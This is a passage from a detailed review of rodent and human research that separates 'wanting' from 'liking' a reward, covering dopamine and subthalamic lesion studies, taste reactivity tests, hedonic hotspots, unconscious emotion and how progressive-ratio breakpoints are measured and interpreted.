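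The mutants also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so their speed could partly reflect better learning. Peciña and colleagues say that high dopamine helps with both speed and learning. The mutation is also present from conception, so the mice's brains developed with too much dopamine and may have adjusted to it in ways that a short-lived increase would not produce. Drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors avoid this developmental problem, and Berridge and Robinson report that these drugs do not increase hedonic reactions either.

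An electric current through an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make a well-fed rat eat eagerly until the current stops. In an older experiment, Berridge and Valenstein tested whether the current does this by making food taste better. They infused tastes into rats' mouths with the current on and off. They found that the current did not increase hedonic reactions, and if anything it made the rats react more aversively to pleasant tastes. The current apparently made rats eat eagerly even though they 'liked' the food no more, and possibly less.

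Berridge and Robinson suggest that the electrode activated the dopamine pathway for 'wanting' and bypassed the system for 'liking'. This is plausible but hard to prove with this method, because the current affects every kind of cell and fibre near the electrode and might, for example, trigger a few aversive movements directly. The result is still striking, because other things that make rats eat more, including hunger, salt shortage, morphine and diazepam, can also make them respond more positively to the taste.

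### Less 'liking' without less 'wanting'

The experiments so far changed 'wanting' and left 'liking' roughly unchanged. To show that the two are fully separable, researchers also need the opposite case, an animal that likes sugar less but works for it as hard as before. This is harder to find. For instance, damage to the ventral pallidum makes rats gape at sweet foods as if they were bitter, which is a very clear loss of 'liking'. But these rats also stop eating, so they seem to have lost 'wanting' as well.

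The best candidate comes from work on the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and that surgeons stimulate to treat Parkinson's disease. Pelloux, Meffre and colleagues (2014), in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, destroyed its cells in rats with a toxin that spares the fibres passing through. They infused sucrose at three increasing strengths, for 30 seconds each, into the mouths of nine lesioned rats and nine controls. The lesioned rats made fewer rhythmic tongue protrusions than the controls at every strength (p < 0.05), but their aversive reactions did not differ.

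The lesioned rats might simply have had trouble moving their tongues. Their unchanged aversive reactions are some evidence against this, but sucrose produces few such reactions, and Pelloux and colleagues did not test a bitter solution, which would have produced many. They also scored only one kind of hedonic reaction, leaving out paw licks and sideways tongue protrusions. In another of their experiments, the lesioned rats moved around more than the controls, so they were not generally sluggish, but they could still have had weak tongues.

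The lesion seems to have dulled unpleasant feelings as well as pleasure. After a mild foot shock, lesioned rats made fewer ultrasonic distress calls than controls, although they froze for as long and jumped about as much during the shock. They also did not learn to avoid a compartment where they had felt sick. These effects resemble emotional blunting more than a specific loss of 'liking'.

Rats with this lesion will work hard for food. Baunez, Dias and colleagues (2005), in *The subthalamic nucleus exerts opposite control on cocaine and 'natural' rewards*, found that the lesion increased rats' motivation for food and greatly decreased their motivation for cocaine. *Role of the Subthalamic Nucleus in the Circuitry Mediating Food- and Cocaine-Seeking* reports the same contrast, with sucrose as the food, on a progressive-ratio schedule, where each reward requires more lever presses than the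 last. Electrical stimulation of the nucleus, which may work by silencing it, had similar effects in *Reducing the desire for cocaine with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*. Stimulation also strengthened rats' preference for a place where they had received food, and that study suggests that it may have made the food more pleasant. Pelloux and colleagues' taste results suggest the opposite, at least for lesions.

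In *Effect of quinolinic acid-induced lesions of the subthalamic nucleus on performance*, however, Bezzina, den Boon and colleagues (2008) found that 14 lesioned rats and 14 controls reached equally high ratios when trained on a progressive-ratio schedule for 150 daily sessions. Both groups went higher when each reward was two food pellets instead of one, so the test could detect a difference in motivation.

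Bezzina and colleagues argue that the lesion had two effects that cancelled out. They used a mathematical model of how fast an animal responds when each reward costs *N* presses. For all but the smallest values of *N*, it comes close to

*R* = 1/*δ* − *N*/*a*

where *R* is the response rate, *δ* is the shortest time the animal needs for one press, and *a* is the length of time for which one reward can keep it active. The model uses *a* as its measure of how much the reward is worth to the animal. The rate falls to zero when *N* = *a*/*δ*. Suppose a healthy rat has a *δ* of 0.5 seconds and an *a* of 50 seconds, so that it gives up at 100 presses. If a lesion slows each press to 0.6 seconds but raises *a* to 60 seconds, the rat still gives up at 100. (These numbers are invented.) When Bezzina and colleagues fitted the model to their rats, they found that both *δ* and *a* were higher after the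 lesion (p < 0.05 for each). The lesioned rats were slower, but food seemed to be worth more to them.

The conclusion that the lesion increased 'wanting' therefore depends partly on the model. The comparison with taste reactions requires only the weaker conclusion that the lesion did not reduce the rats' willingness to work for food, which does not depend on the model.

This evidence is weaker because the taste scores and the progressive-ratio results come from different rats in different laboratories. Another group of lesioned rats, tested by Pelloux and colleagues, readily pressed levers for sweet solutions. At first both lesioned and control rats chose saccharin, which is very sweet but has no calories, over a blander glucose solution. After nights on which they could drink only one or the other, the lesioned rats switched to glucose, while the controls still preferred saccharin until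 the sessions became longer. Pelloux and colleagues think the lesioned rats were working more for calories than for the pleasure of sweetness. If so, an animal can work hard for food for reasons that have little to do with how it tastes.

| Change to the brain | Seeking and eating | Response to sweetness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-OHDA lesion, rats | Stopped | Hedonic reactions no lower than controls' | Berridge and Robinson |
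| No dopamine from birth, mice | Starved beside food | Still preferred sucrose (a choice test) | Cannon and Palmiter for the preference |
| Transporter at 10% of normal, mice | Increased | Hedonic reactions no stronger | Peciña and colleagues |
| Current in the lateral hypothalamus, rats | Increased | No more hedonic, perhaps more aversive | Berridge and Valenstein |
| Damage to the ventral pallidum, rats | Stopped | Aversive reactions | Berridge and Robinson, reviewing earlier work |
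| Subthalamic lesion, rats | Unchanged or increased for food | Fewer hedonic reactions | Pelloux and colleagues for taste; Bezzina and colleagues and others for work |

Most of the dopamine evidence relies on failures to find a difference in taste reactions. This is a weakness because scores on the taste reactivity test are low and variable, and an insensitive test will often show no difference. The results are still credible because the test did detect other changes in the same lesioned rats, including the effects of stronger sucrose, diazepam and learned nausea. The taste result for subthalamic lesions is a positive finding, but it comes from a single experiment with 18 rats. The evidence that an animal can lose 'wanting' and keep 'liking' is therefore a good deal stronger than the evidence that it can lose 'liking' and keep 'wanting'.

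### Dopamine during a meal

A recent study seems to link dopamine to pleasure again. In *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) let mice that were not short of food lick a spout for Ensure, a sweet nutritional drink. The spout alternated every two minutes between full-strength Ensure and Ensure diluted to 20%. The mice started about as many bouts of drinking on each, but the bouts lasted longer when the drink was stronger. Adding bitter quinine to full-strength Ensure shortened the bouts even though the calories stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the number of bouts as a measure of seeking food and their length as a measure of palatability.

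The researchers recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the accumbens. The neurons became active just before a mouse began to lick and stayed active throughout the bout. They responded more to full-strength Ensure than to diluted Ensure. Hunger increased their response and nausea reduced it, as would be expected if they tracked how good the drink was.

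Zhu and colleagues then controlled the neurons with light. When each lick of diluted Ensure triggered a burst of stimulation, adjusted to imitate the response to the full-strength drink, the mice drank for longer at a time but did not start more bouts. Inhibiting the neurons during licking shortened the bouts. The same amount of stimulation had no effect when it was not timed to licking, and stimulating the neurons while the mice were not eating did not make them go to the food. This may explain why animals ate less in most earlier experiments, which stimulated dopamine neurons without regard to when the animals were eating.

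One interpretation is that dopamine contributes to 'liking' after all. The neurons respond in proportion to palatability, and activating them makes mice treat a weak drink like a rich one. The study also gave mice the two drinks in separate sessions, so they couldn't compare them. The mice licked in bouts of similar length for both drinks, but the neurons still responded more to the richer one. This is hard to explain if the neurons only reflect how long the mouse is going to lick.

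Alternatively, other parts of the brain may assess how good the drink is, and the dopamine neurons may turn that assessment into a pull towards the next lick. A mouse at a spout has to keep choosing to drink, so a longer bout could mean that the drink tastes better or that the mouse is more strongly drawn to continue. Zhu and colleagues seem to lean towards a similar view when they link their findings to other evidence that dopamine invigorates movement. They also found that mice drank diluted Ensure, in short bouts, even while their dopamine neurons were less active than usual.

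Zhu and colleagues counted licks and timed bouts but did not score the mice's orofacial reactions (movements of the mouth and face). Those scores would have helped to decide between these readings. The researchers say further studies are needed on how dopamine neurons affect the subjective side of eating. "Hedonic eating" in the title means eating because food is palatable rather than because the body needs it, and does not imply that they measured pleasure.

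The second reading agrees better with the other evidence. Rats with almost no dopamine still reacted to sucrose, which would not happen if the reaction depended on these neurons. But Zhu and colleagues' result on timing weakens part of the older case. The transporter mutants had high dopamine all the time, and dopamine-stimulating drugs act for minutes or hours whatever the animal is doing. If dopamine affects behaviour at the spout only when it arrives with the licks, these experiments might have missed an effect on 'liking' that also depends on timing. A direct test would be to infuse diluted Ensure through a tube into the mouth, stimulate the neurons only during the infusion, and score the tongue protrusions. If the protrusions increased, dopamine would have some role in 'liking', even if 'liking' can occur without it.

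On either reading, 'wanting' may continue after the animal reaches the food. A mouse with weak dopamine responses might walk to the spout as often as other mice but leave after a few licks. This would look like consummatory anhedonia because the deficit appears during consumption, but the mouse could 'like' each lick as much as ever and not feel drawn to take another.

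## Whether taste reactions are reflexes, evaluations or felt pleasure

When a rat licks its lips at sugar, an observer could draw three conclusions. The most cautious is that the rat's brainstem, the lowest part of its brain, can produce the movements. A bolder one is that its forebrain, which includes the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, has evaluated the sugar and shaped the movements to match. The boldest is that the rat feels pleasure. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

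### Reactions without a forebrain

A decerebrate rat, whose brainstem has been surgically disconnected from its forebrain, can survive with careful nursing. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren compared ten decerebrate rats with twelve intact ones. The decerebrate rats did not move about and did nothing spontaneously except groom, but they reacted to tastes very similarly to the intact rats.

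Berridge and Robinson note that infants born with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain is missing, still react to tastes. The movements that scorers count as hedonic or aversive therefore do not require a forebrain, so their presence alone cannot show that a forebrain has evaluated the taste.

Grill and Norgren also tested ten "thalamic" rats, which had lost the front of the forebrain but still had the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, connected to the brainstem. Although they had more brain left than the decerebrate rats, they reacted to every taste as if it were quinine. Perhaps some of the remaining tissue drives the brainstem to reject tastes, and structures further forward normally suppress this. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the important loss in animals like these is the ventral pallidum.

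Hunger still makes decerebrate rats readier to accept a taste, but the rats did not learn to reject a taste that Grill and Norgren paired with illness. Without the forebrain, the brainstem apparently cannot change its reactions to a taste based on what happened after an earlier meal.

### Could dopamine loss leave only reflexes?

The rats that had lost their dopamine reacted normally to sucrose, and Berridge and Robinson concluded that they still 'liked' it. The decerebrate rats suggest another possible explanation. Losing dopamine might have both abolished the forebrain's 'liking' and cut the forebrain's control over the brainstem, which would go on producing tongue protrusions to sugar by reflex. The rats would then react normally to sucrose without 'liking' it.

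Berridge and Robinson credit this objection to Jane Stewart and call it forebrain decoupling. More tests with sugar and quinine could not resolve it, because decerebrate rats react normally to both. A learned aversion could be used to test it, because it changes an intact rat's reactions but not a decerebrate rat's. If dopamine loss had decoupled the forebrain, the lesioned rats should have kept licking their lips at a sweet taste that had been paired with illness.

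In the experiment with saccharin, Polycose and lithium chloride, the eight lesioned rats came to reject the mixture, as did the seven controls. The two groups did not differ significantly in hedonic or aversive reactions before or after the training.

With groups this small, finding no difference between them is weak evidence that they were equal. The lesioned rats could have learned somewhat less than the controls without it being detected. However, the simple form of the decoupling hypothesis predicts no shift at all, and the lesioned rats shifted a long way, which is a large enough change to show with few animals.

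The evidence is thinner for the rats that matter most, those with the greatest dopamine loss. Seven of the eight had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, but only three had also lost more than 99% in the accumbens. All three made many more aversive reactions after the training (p < 0.01). Two stopped making hedonic reactions altogether, but the third made as many as before, so the drop in hedonic reactions across the three was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The third rat's result is hard to interpret, because it seems to have gaped more while licking its lips just as much.

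The reply also assumes that a learned aversion needs the forebrain. Besides the evidence from decerebrate rats, *A Subregion of Insular Cortex Is Required for Rapid Taste-Visceral Integration* offers some support. It reports that damage to part of the insular cortex, a forebrain region, weakened rats' avoidance of a taste they had experienced with lithium chloride. The earlier worry that nausea had made Berridge and Robinson's rats wary of anything from the tube matters less here. Decerebrate rats did not change their reactions after similar pairings, so wariness of either the taste or the tube would suggest that the forebrain was still communicating with the brainstem.

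A narrower version of the objection is still possible. The forebrain might use one route to signal to the brainstem that a taste is dangerous and another to signal that it is good, and dopamine loss might cut only the second. Diazepam increased the lesioned rats' hedonic reactions, but this doesn't rule out the objection, because the drug could have worked without the forebrain. Benzodiazepines (the family of drugs that includes diazepam) have the same effect when researchers inject them directly into the hindbrain. Injecting an opioid into the accumbens of dopamine-depleted rats would be more informative, because an increase in tongue protrusions would have to start in the forebrain.

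### A judgement or a change in the taste?

Even if the forebrain controls taste reactions, they might not be evaluations. Berridge and Robinson discuss a proposal by Nader and colleagues that the reactions reflect a food's sensory properties instead of its pleasantness. On this view, a rat that has been ill after saccharin gapes at it because the memory creates a kind of illusion that saccharin tastes bitter. Gaping would be a fixed reflex to bitterness, and learning would change only what the rat tastes.

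People can report both how a food tastes and how much they like it. Those who have been ill after eating a sweet food say it tastes as sweet as before but is now unpleasant. Hungry people rate sweet tastes as more pleasant but no sweeter. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, changes how pleasant people find food but not how sweet it seems. Unless rats differ from people in all these cases, changes in their taste reactions are more likely to come from evaluation than from altered sensation.

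Salt is a harder case, because a shortage of salt does seem to change the sensation. People who are short of salt find salty food saltier. But a stronger salty taste should make rats gape more at very salty water, and rats that are short of salt lick their lips at it instead. Salt shortage can also increase hedonic reactions to a sour or bitter taste that a rat has previously tasted with salt, which a change in the tongue's response to salt can hardly explain.

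Several findings count against another suggestion, from Roy Wise, that the reactions show only whether an animal will swallow or reject something. A rat that has eaten its fill refuses more food, even when an experimenter runs it into the mouth, and makes fewer hedonic reactions. But it does not start to gape, even after swallowing up to a tenth of its weight in a rich solution. In an experiment by Galaverna and colleagues, rats with damage to the central amygdala (part of a structure deep in the forebrain) did not drink more salt solution when they were short of salt, or swallow more of it when it came through a tube. Their taste reactions still became more positive in the usual way.

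*Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* makes a similar separation through learning. Rats were given a taste followed by a high dose of lithium chloride, a lower dose, or lactose. All three treatments made them drink less of it and prefer it less, but only the high dose, the one Berridge and Robinson had used, increased their aversive reactions. The other two groups had apparently learned to avoid the taste without coming to dislike it, much as a person might refuse a favourite food that gives them indigestion.

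### Hedonic hotspots

Researchers can also test for evaluation by changing the forebrain directly. A hedonic hotspot is a small brain site where certain drugs increase positive reactions to a sweet taste. To look for one, researchers implant fine guide tubes that end just above a candidate site, inject a tiny amount of a drug, infuse sugar into the rat's mouth and score its reactions. They compare these scores with the same rat's scores after an injection of a harmless solution. When researchers plot the sites from many rats on a map of the brain, those where the drug increased the reactions tend to cluster.

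By 2026, researchers had found hotspots in one quadrant of the inner part of the accumbens, the rear half of the ventral pallidum, and small parts of the orbitofrontal and insular cortex. They had also found one in the parabrachial nucleus of the brainstem, so the brainstem may do more than act on signals from higher brain regions. The same opioid drugs can reduce hedonic reactions at sites in other parts of the accumbens, called coldspots.

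Murata and Berridge added the olfactory tubercle, which receives smell signals and is continuous with the accumbens. They gave each rat three drugs and a harmless solution on different days. The drugs were DAMGO, which stimulates one type of opioid receptor; orexin-A, a messenger made by the brain; and muscimol, which inhibits neurons. Each injection delivered 0.2 microlitres to each side of the brain, into the inner front part of the tubercle in 13 rats and the outer front part in 12. The sucrose infusion began 25 minutes later.

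| Drug | Hedonic reactions, inner site | Hedonic reactions, outer site |
|---|---|---|
| DAMGO | 173% of the level after the harmless solution | 61% |
| Orexin-A | 183% | No significant change |
| Muscimol | 198% | No significant change |

The drugs did not set off tongue movements on their own, because the rats made no hedonic reactions between the drug injection and the start of the sucrose infusion. The drugs also did not make all mouth movements more vigorous, because at the inner site DAMGO and orexin-A reduced the rats' few aversive reactions to sucrose by about half or more. Both results would be expected if the drugs made the sugar more pleasant to the rat, though the drugs might also have made the brainstem more ready to produce hedonic movements in particular.

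The drug with the largest effect inhibits neurons. Murata and Berridge hypothesize that this is because many neurons in the tubercle inhibit other structures, including the ventral pallidum, so inhibiting these neurons would make those structures more active. Nobody has shown that the tubercle works this way.

The evidence for the inner hotspot is fairly strong for a single study, because three different drugs had similar effects there and none increased the reactions a millimetre or two away. The evidence for the outer coldspot is weaker. DAMGO lowered the scores there when Murata and Berridge compared it directly with the harmless solution (p = 0.014), but an overall test of the four treatments at that site found no significant effect (p = 0.21). They tested only one dose of each drug, because repeated injections scar the tissue and make later ones less effective.

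In another 12 rats, half of which received DAMGO at the inner site, Murata and Berridge looked for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Fos rose within about a quarter of a millimetre of the injection. It also seemed to rise in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and orbitofrontal cortex, which would fit their idea that the hotspots work as a network, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for testing 22 regions. An increase in part of the ventral tegmental area did remain significant. That area supplies the accumbens with dopamine, so an injection into a hotspot may well raise 'wanting' along with 'liking'.

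Hotspot studies are a little circular as evidence about 'liking', since researchers find the hotspots by counting tongue protrusions and then use the hotspots to explain the protrusions. The studies show directly that small changes in the forebrain can make the same sugar produce more positive reactions. Interpreting these reactions as 'liking' depends on other evidence, such as the effects of hunger and learning, and the finding that opioid drugs change how pleasant people say their food is.

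### What happens when the ventral pallidum fails

Rats with a damaged ventral pallidum gape at sugar, whereas losing a hotspot that only amplified 'liking' might just make them react to it a little less. Berridge and Robinson cite lesions made with toxins that kill cells in a limited area, so the effect does not require damage as extensive as that in the thalamic rats. Tanaka and Tanabe, reviewing later work, report that temporarily inactivating the rear part of the ventral pallidum with a drug also abolishes hedonic reactions and increases disgust, so the change is unlikely to be only a side effect of a rat's slow decline after surgery.

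These rats are good evidence that the forebrain shapes taste reactions. Their brainstems can presumably still produce tongue protrusions in response to sugar, as a decerebrate rat's can, but the rats gape instead. Something in the damaged forebrain must be overriding the brainstem's usual reaction.

However, activity in the rear ventral pallidum, a supposed pleasure site, is not a reliable sign that an animal is pleased. Tanaka and Tanabe gave mice water, saccharin or quinine, which the mice disliked, and then looked there for cells that had switched on the gene *c-fos*, a sign of recent activity. They found it in about 0.3% of cells after water and 1.2% after quinine, while saccharin made no significant difference. The surrounding sites showed no such effect.

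Earlier recordings in rats found the opposite, with neurons there firing faster for sucrose than for water or very salty water. Tanaka and Tanabe suggest that timing could explain the conflict. The recordings covered only the first second after the infusion, whereas *c-fos* reflects activity over the whole two minutes, so a brief, strong burst at a sweet taste might produce less *c-fos* than a weaker, longer response. They have not tested this. It may also be that some cells in this small area respond to good tastes and others to bad ones. Either way, activity in a hotspot is a poor substitute for watching the animal's reactions.

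### Can 'liking' go unfelt?

Berridge and Robinson state that the taste reactivity test does not measure subjective pleasure. They think that decerebrate animals and anencephalic infants almost certainly feel nothing when they react. This is plausible but assumes that a brainstem alone cannot support experience. Berridge notes elsewhere that neuroscientists disagree about whether consciousness depends mainly on the cortex or on structures beneath it.

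It would help to find people with intact brains who react to something good or bad without feeling anything, because they could be asked what they feel. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that such cases exist. They go beyond the familiar claim that people can be unaware of what caused a feeling, and propose that the reaction itself can be unconscious, so that people who look for a feeling find none even though the reaction affects what they do.

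Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe an experiment by Fischman and Foltin in which people recovering from addiction chose between a button that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, participants pressed the cocaine button more often, although they reported no more effect than from salt water and their hearts did not respond. They thought they had been sampling the two equally. Anselme and Robinson take this as a sign of unconscious 'wanting'. The result is less clearly a sign of 'liking', since the participants could have been drawn to the button without any hedonic reaction to the drug.

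*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) describes the best-known experiment on the question. Thirty-nine students said how thirsty they were, then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. The faces they could see were neutral, but just before each one an angry, neutral or happy face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for them to recognise. After eight trials, they rated their mood and arousal and could pour and drink as much as they liked from a pitcher of fruit drink. Half did the ratings first and half the drinking.

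The hidden faces made a large difference to thirsty students, as these estimates from the paper's statistical model show:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

The effects on pouring and drinking were significant (p < 0.01 for each). The differences in mood were small, not significant, and opposite to the predicted direction. Students who were not thirsty showed no reliable effect. Winkielman and colleagues later flashed faces and asked the students to pick each one out of a pair. The students were right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

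In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip of a drink and then rated it. Thirsty students who had been shown happy faces wanted about half a cup more of it, while those shown angry faces wanted only a sip or two. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight away would also pay 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. A 20-item questionnaire, with items from "excited" to "afraid", showed no reliable change in mood. The faces did not change how delicious or sweet the students found the drink.

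That last result makes the experiment an awkward example of unconscious 'liking'. The faces changed how much of the drink people took, how much more they wanted and what they would pay, all of which are closer to 'wanting'. Winkielman and colleagues accept this, and explain the results by a change in the drink's incentive value. They still infer an unfelt positive or negative reaction, but to the faces rather than the drink. Nobody measured an unfelt hedonic reaction to the drink, which would be the closest match to a rat that licks its lips at sugar and feels nothing.

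### Doubts about the hidden faces

The order of the questions is also a problem. In the second experiment, the faces affected the price students offered for the drink only when they rated the drink before their mood. Students who rated their mood first offered about the same price after either kind of face. To show an unfelt reaction, the same people would need to report an unchanged mood straight after the faces and then offer a different price, and neither group did both. The students whose offers changed may have had a brief feeling that was gone by the time they reached the mood questionnaire. The drinking results combine the two orders, so they cannot rule this out.

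Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a change in mood is never conclusive. A mood scale may also measure the wrong aspect of mood. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* found that hidden emotional words changed the potency of people's mood (roughly, how strong or weak they felt) but not its pleasantness. Winkielman and colleagues' 20-item questionnaire included the word "strong", and the answers were almost the same after happy and angry faces, so it is less likely to have missed a change in potency.

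The results may also be less reliable than they look. The samples were small, the effects were confined to some measures, and a later round of trials in each experiment, with the opposite kind of face, had no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that the students' reactions to the faces had worn off by then. Replication Index's *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a post on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, casts doubt on a 1993 study by Murphy and Zajonc that helped to establish the method of hidden faces. In that study's first experiment, 16 people saw the hidden faces, and four comparisons all came out just significant, which would be unusually lucky. The blogger had also tried and failed to produce similar effects.

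The post does not examine the drink experiments, and problems in the earlier study don't show that these later ones are wrong. But the drink experiments are too small and too dependent on a disputed method to be strong evidence on their own. Unconscious 'liking' is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis. The evidence for unconscious 'wanting' is somewhat better, because the cocaine study also supports it and does not rely on hidden faces.

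### What a rat's face can show about its feelings

Some researchers reject the idea of an unfelt emotion. According to Berridge, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that people's reports of their feelings are the best evidence of it. LeDoux grants that animals and infants react to threats and other events, but assumes that animals' reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about animal emotions for a different reason. She argues that an emotion such as anger requires concepts that dogs do not have.

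Berridge replies that anyone may define "emotion" as a feeling, but a definition can't settle what happens in a brain. He also accuses LeDoux of a double standard for accepting other people's reports of their feelings but asking for proof in animals, when nobody can prove what another adult feels either. This is a good reply to the claim that rats feel nothing, but it doesn't show that they feel something, and Berridge doesn't say that it does. He and LeDoux agree that a reaction and a feeling differ, so neither would treat tongue protrusions as proof of pleasure.

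The reactions can still be evidence about pleasure, because hunger, salt shortage and illness after a meal change them in rats much as they change felt pleasure in people. If rats feel pleasure in taste, that pleasure should usually rise and fall with these reactions. The parallel is much weaker evidence that rats feel pleasure at all, since an unfelt evaluation could follow the same pattern.

A loss of the reactions may be more informative than their presence. Anselme and Robinson point out that some evidence suggests 'liking' can occur without felt liking, but none suggests felt liking can occur without 'liking'. If pleasure in a taste always depends on the underlying reaction, a rat that has lost its 'liking' for sugar has also lost any pleasure it took in sugar. But the evidence may be missing only because few people have looked for it, and a rat can stop protruding its tongue because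 the muscles no longer work. A rat that still reacts normally to sugar, and learns to reject it after illness, has a forebrain that evaluates the taste. It could still have lost the feeling that accompanied that evaluation, and the taste reactivity test would not detect the loss.

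## Progressive-ratio schedules and the breakpoint

In the taste reactivity test, the rat gets sugar without having to work for it. To measure how hard a rat will work for a reward, researchers often use a progressive-ratio schedule, in which each reward requires more responses than the last. The breakpoint is the last requirement the animal completes before it stops working. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of motivation, but several other things can change it.

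### The rising price of a pellet

In *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, Hodos (1961) trained four rats to press a lever for a reward. Each reward required a fixed number of presses more than the one before. Hodos varied the concentration and volume of the reward, and found that the length of the last run of presses a rat completed was related both to the reward and to how deprived the rat was.

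Many laboratories now use steps that grow as the session goes on. They follow a formula that *Effects of optimism on motivation in rats* credits to Roberts and Bennett:

*F*(*n*) = 5e^(0.2*n*) − 5

Here *F*(*n*), rounded to the nearest whole number, is the number of presses required for the *n*th reward, and e is about 2.718. The first reward requires 5 × 1.221 − 5 = 1.1, or one press. The tenth requires 5 × 7.389 − 5 = 31.9, or 32 presses. The requirement climbs slowly at first, reaching only 9 presses for the fifth reward, but the thirteenth takes 62, the fourteenth 77 and the sixteenth 118.

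A rat therefore has to press 126 times in total to earn ten pellets, and 568 times to earn sixteen. Suppose a drug lowers a rat's breakpoint from 118 to 32, so that it earns ten pellets instead of sixteen. The breakpoint has fallen by 73%, but the number of pellets by only 38%. A paper that reports breakpoints will seem to have found a much larger effect than one that reports pellets, even if the rats behaved identically. High breakpoints are also imprecise. The requirement after 118 is 145, so a rat that gives up after ten of those presses has the same breakpoint as one that gives up after 144.

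It is unclear how much step size affects the breakpoint. Stafford and Branch (1998), in *Effects of step-size and break-point criterion on progressive-ratio performance*, tested pigeons with fixed steps of different sizes and found that the breakpoint hardly changed. A bird that stops at 100 pecks has completed 20 ratios with steps of five, but only ten with steps of ten. However, Olarte-Sánchez, Valencia-Torres and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule*, cite work in rats as evidence that step size does affect the breakpoint. It is safer not to compare breakpoints between laboratories that use different steps.

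### Deciding when an animal has stopped

Animals often pause and then go back to work, so researchers have to decide how long a pause counts as stopping. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues chose five minutes without a press. *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons is required for the encoding of reward prediction* (2023) used the same formula but allowed 20 minutes without a reward. In *Social isolation increases impulsive choice with minor changes on metabolic function* (2025), the session ended after five minutes without a reward. *The Impact of Vertical Sleeve Gastrectomy on Behavioral and Reward-Related Outcomes* (2026) had no rule about pauses and took the last ratio each mouse completed in two and a half hours as the breakpoint.

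These rules can give very different results for the same behaviour. A rat that pressed once every four seconds without pausing would need just over four minutes for 62 presses, but more than five for 77. If the session ends after five minutes without a pellet, the rat's breakpoint is 62. With a 20-minute limit, it could reach 268, which would take about 18 minutes. A rule that ends the session after five minutes without a press would never stop it. The breakpoint of 62 reflects the rat's speed and is a poor measure of its interest in food.

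Stafford and Branch compared pause limits of 5 and 15 minutes in pigeons, which completed more ratios under the longer limit. A session time limit can also cut an animal's work short. Jackson, Lightman and Robinson (2024), in *Characterisation of behaviours relevant to apathy syndrome in the aged male rat*, stopped their sessions after an hour, when some rats were still pressing. They analysed those rats' scores separately as the "final ratio completed", because a rat that runs out of time has not shown where it would have given up.

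### Low breakpoints in animals that still 'like' the reward

Many researchers attribute a fall in breakpoint to weaker 'wanting'. *Sex and estrogens alter the action of glucagon-like peptide-1 on reward*, for example, describes the schedule as mainly a measure of wanting. But a rat that 'likes' sugar as much as ever might also stop early because it finds the work more taxing, dislikes delay, is full, has trouble moving or never properly learned the task.

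In *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors*, Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020) controlled for the value of the reward by giving mice two levers that delivered the same small drop of milk. One lever required between 1 and 160 presses, depending on the day, and the other had to be held down for 5 or 10 seconds. Because the reward was the same, a mouse would have reason to switch levers if it found pressing more effortful, but not if it only cared less about milk. The dopamine blocker haloperidol changed the mice's choices in this task but not in a companion task that compared rewards. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the drug affects decisions about effort but not about value. The result doesn't entirely separate effort from movement, though, since a drug that slows a mouse down could make 40 presses much harder without making it harder to hold a lever down.

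An animal may stop pressing because it is full, since it eats what it earns. With the exponential formula, however, it earns little food. Sixteen standard 45-milligram pellets weigh about 0.7 grams, while Jackson and colleagues' rats got 18 grams of food a day even when their diet was restricted. Researchers can check for fullness by reducing the number of presses required at the end. In *Altered Risk-Based Decision Making following Adolescent Alcohol Use Results from an Imbalance in Reinforcement Learning in Rats*, 12 rats worked for one, two or four pellets at a time. For 15 minutes immediately after each session, every press counted as a completed ratio. The rats pressed at similar rates after all three reward sizes, so differences in fullness probably did not explain differences in their breakpoints.

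A large meal before the session is a bigger problem. Jackson and colleagues tested their rats both on a restricted diet and with free access to food, which helps show whether a difference between groups depends on hunger. Fullness can also reduce 'liking', since rats that are full of calories make fewer hedonic reactions.

To check for poor movement, researchers can measure how fast an animal presses when each reward takes few presses. The social isolation study did this in a separate half-hour session with one press per reward. *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation in male rats* (2018) instead uses the progressive-ratio session itself, taking the peak response rate as a measure of motor output and the speed at which responding then declines as a measure of motivation.

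Restlessness can cause the opposite mistake by keeping the breakpoint high in an animal that has lost interest in the reward. *A Novel Strategy for Dissecting Goal-Directed Action and Arousal Components of Motivated Behavior* (Bailey, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) reports that mice pressed more persistently on a progressive-ratio schedule after an injection of methamphetamine. Other mice had to hold a lever down for two seconds to earn the first reward and 13% longer for each one after that, so that the twentieth took about 20 seconds. Hungry mice earned more rewards in this task than well-fed ones, which shows that it also responds to motivation. On methamphetamine, the mice made many presses that were too brief to earn milk, but did no more of the sustained holding that earned it. The drug had apparently made them more active without making them more eager for the reward. Mice with excess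 dopamine also move around more than usual, so their high breakpoints are hard to interpret for the same reason.

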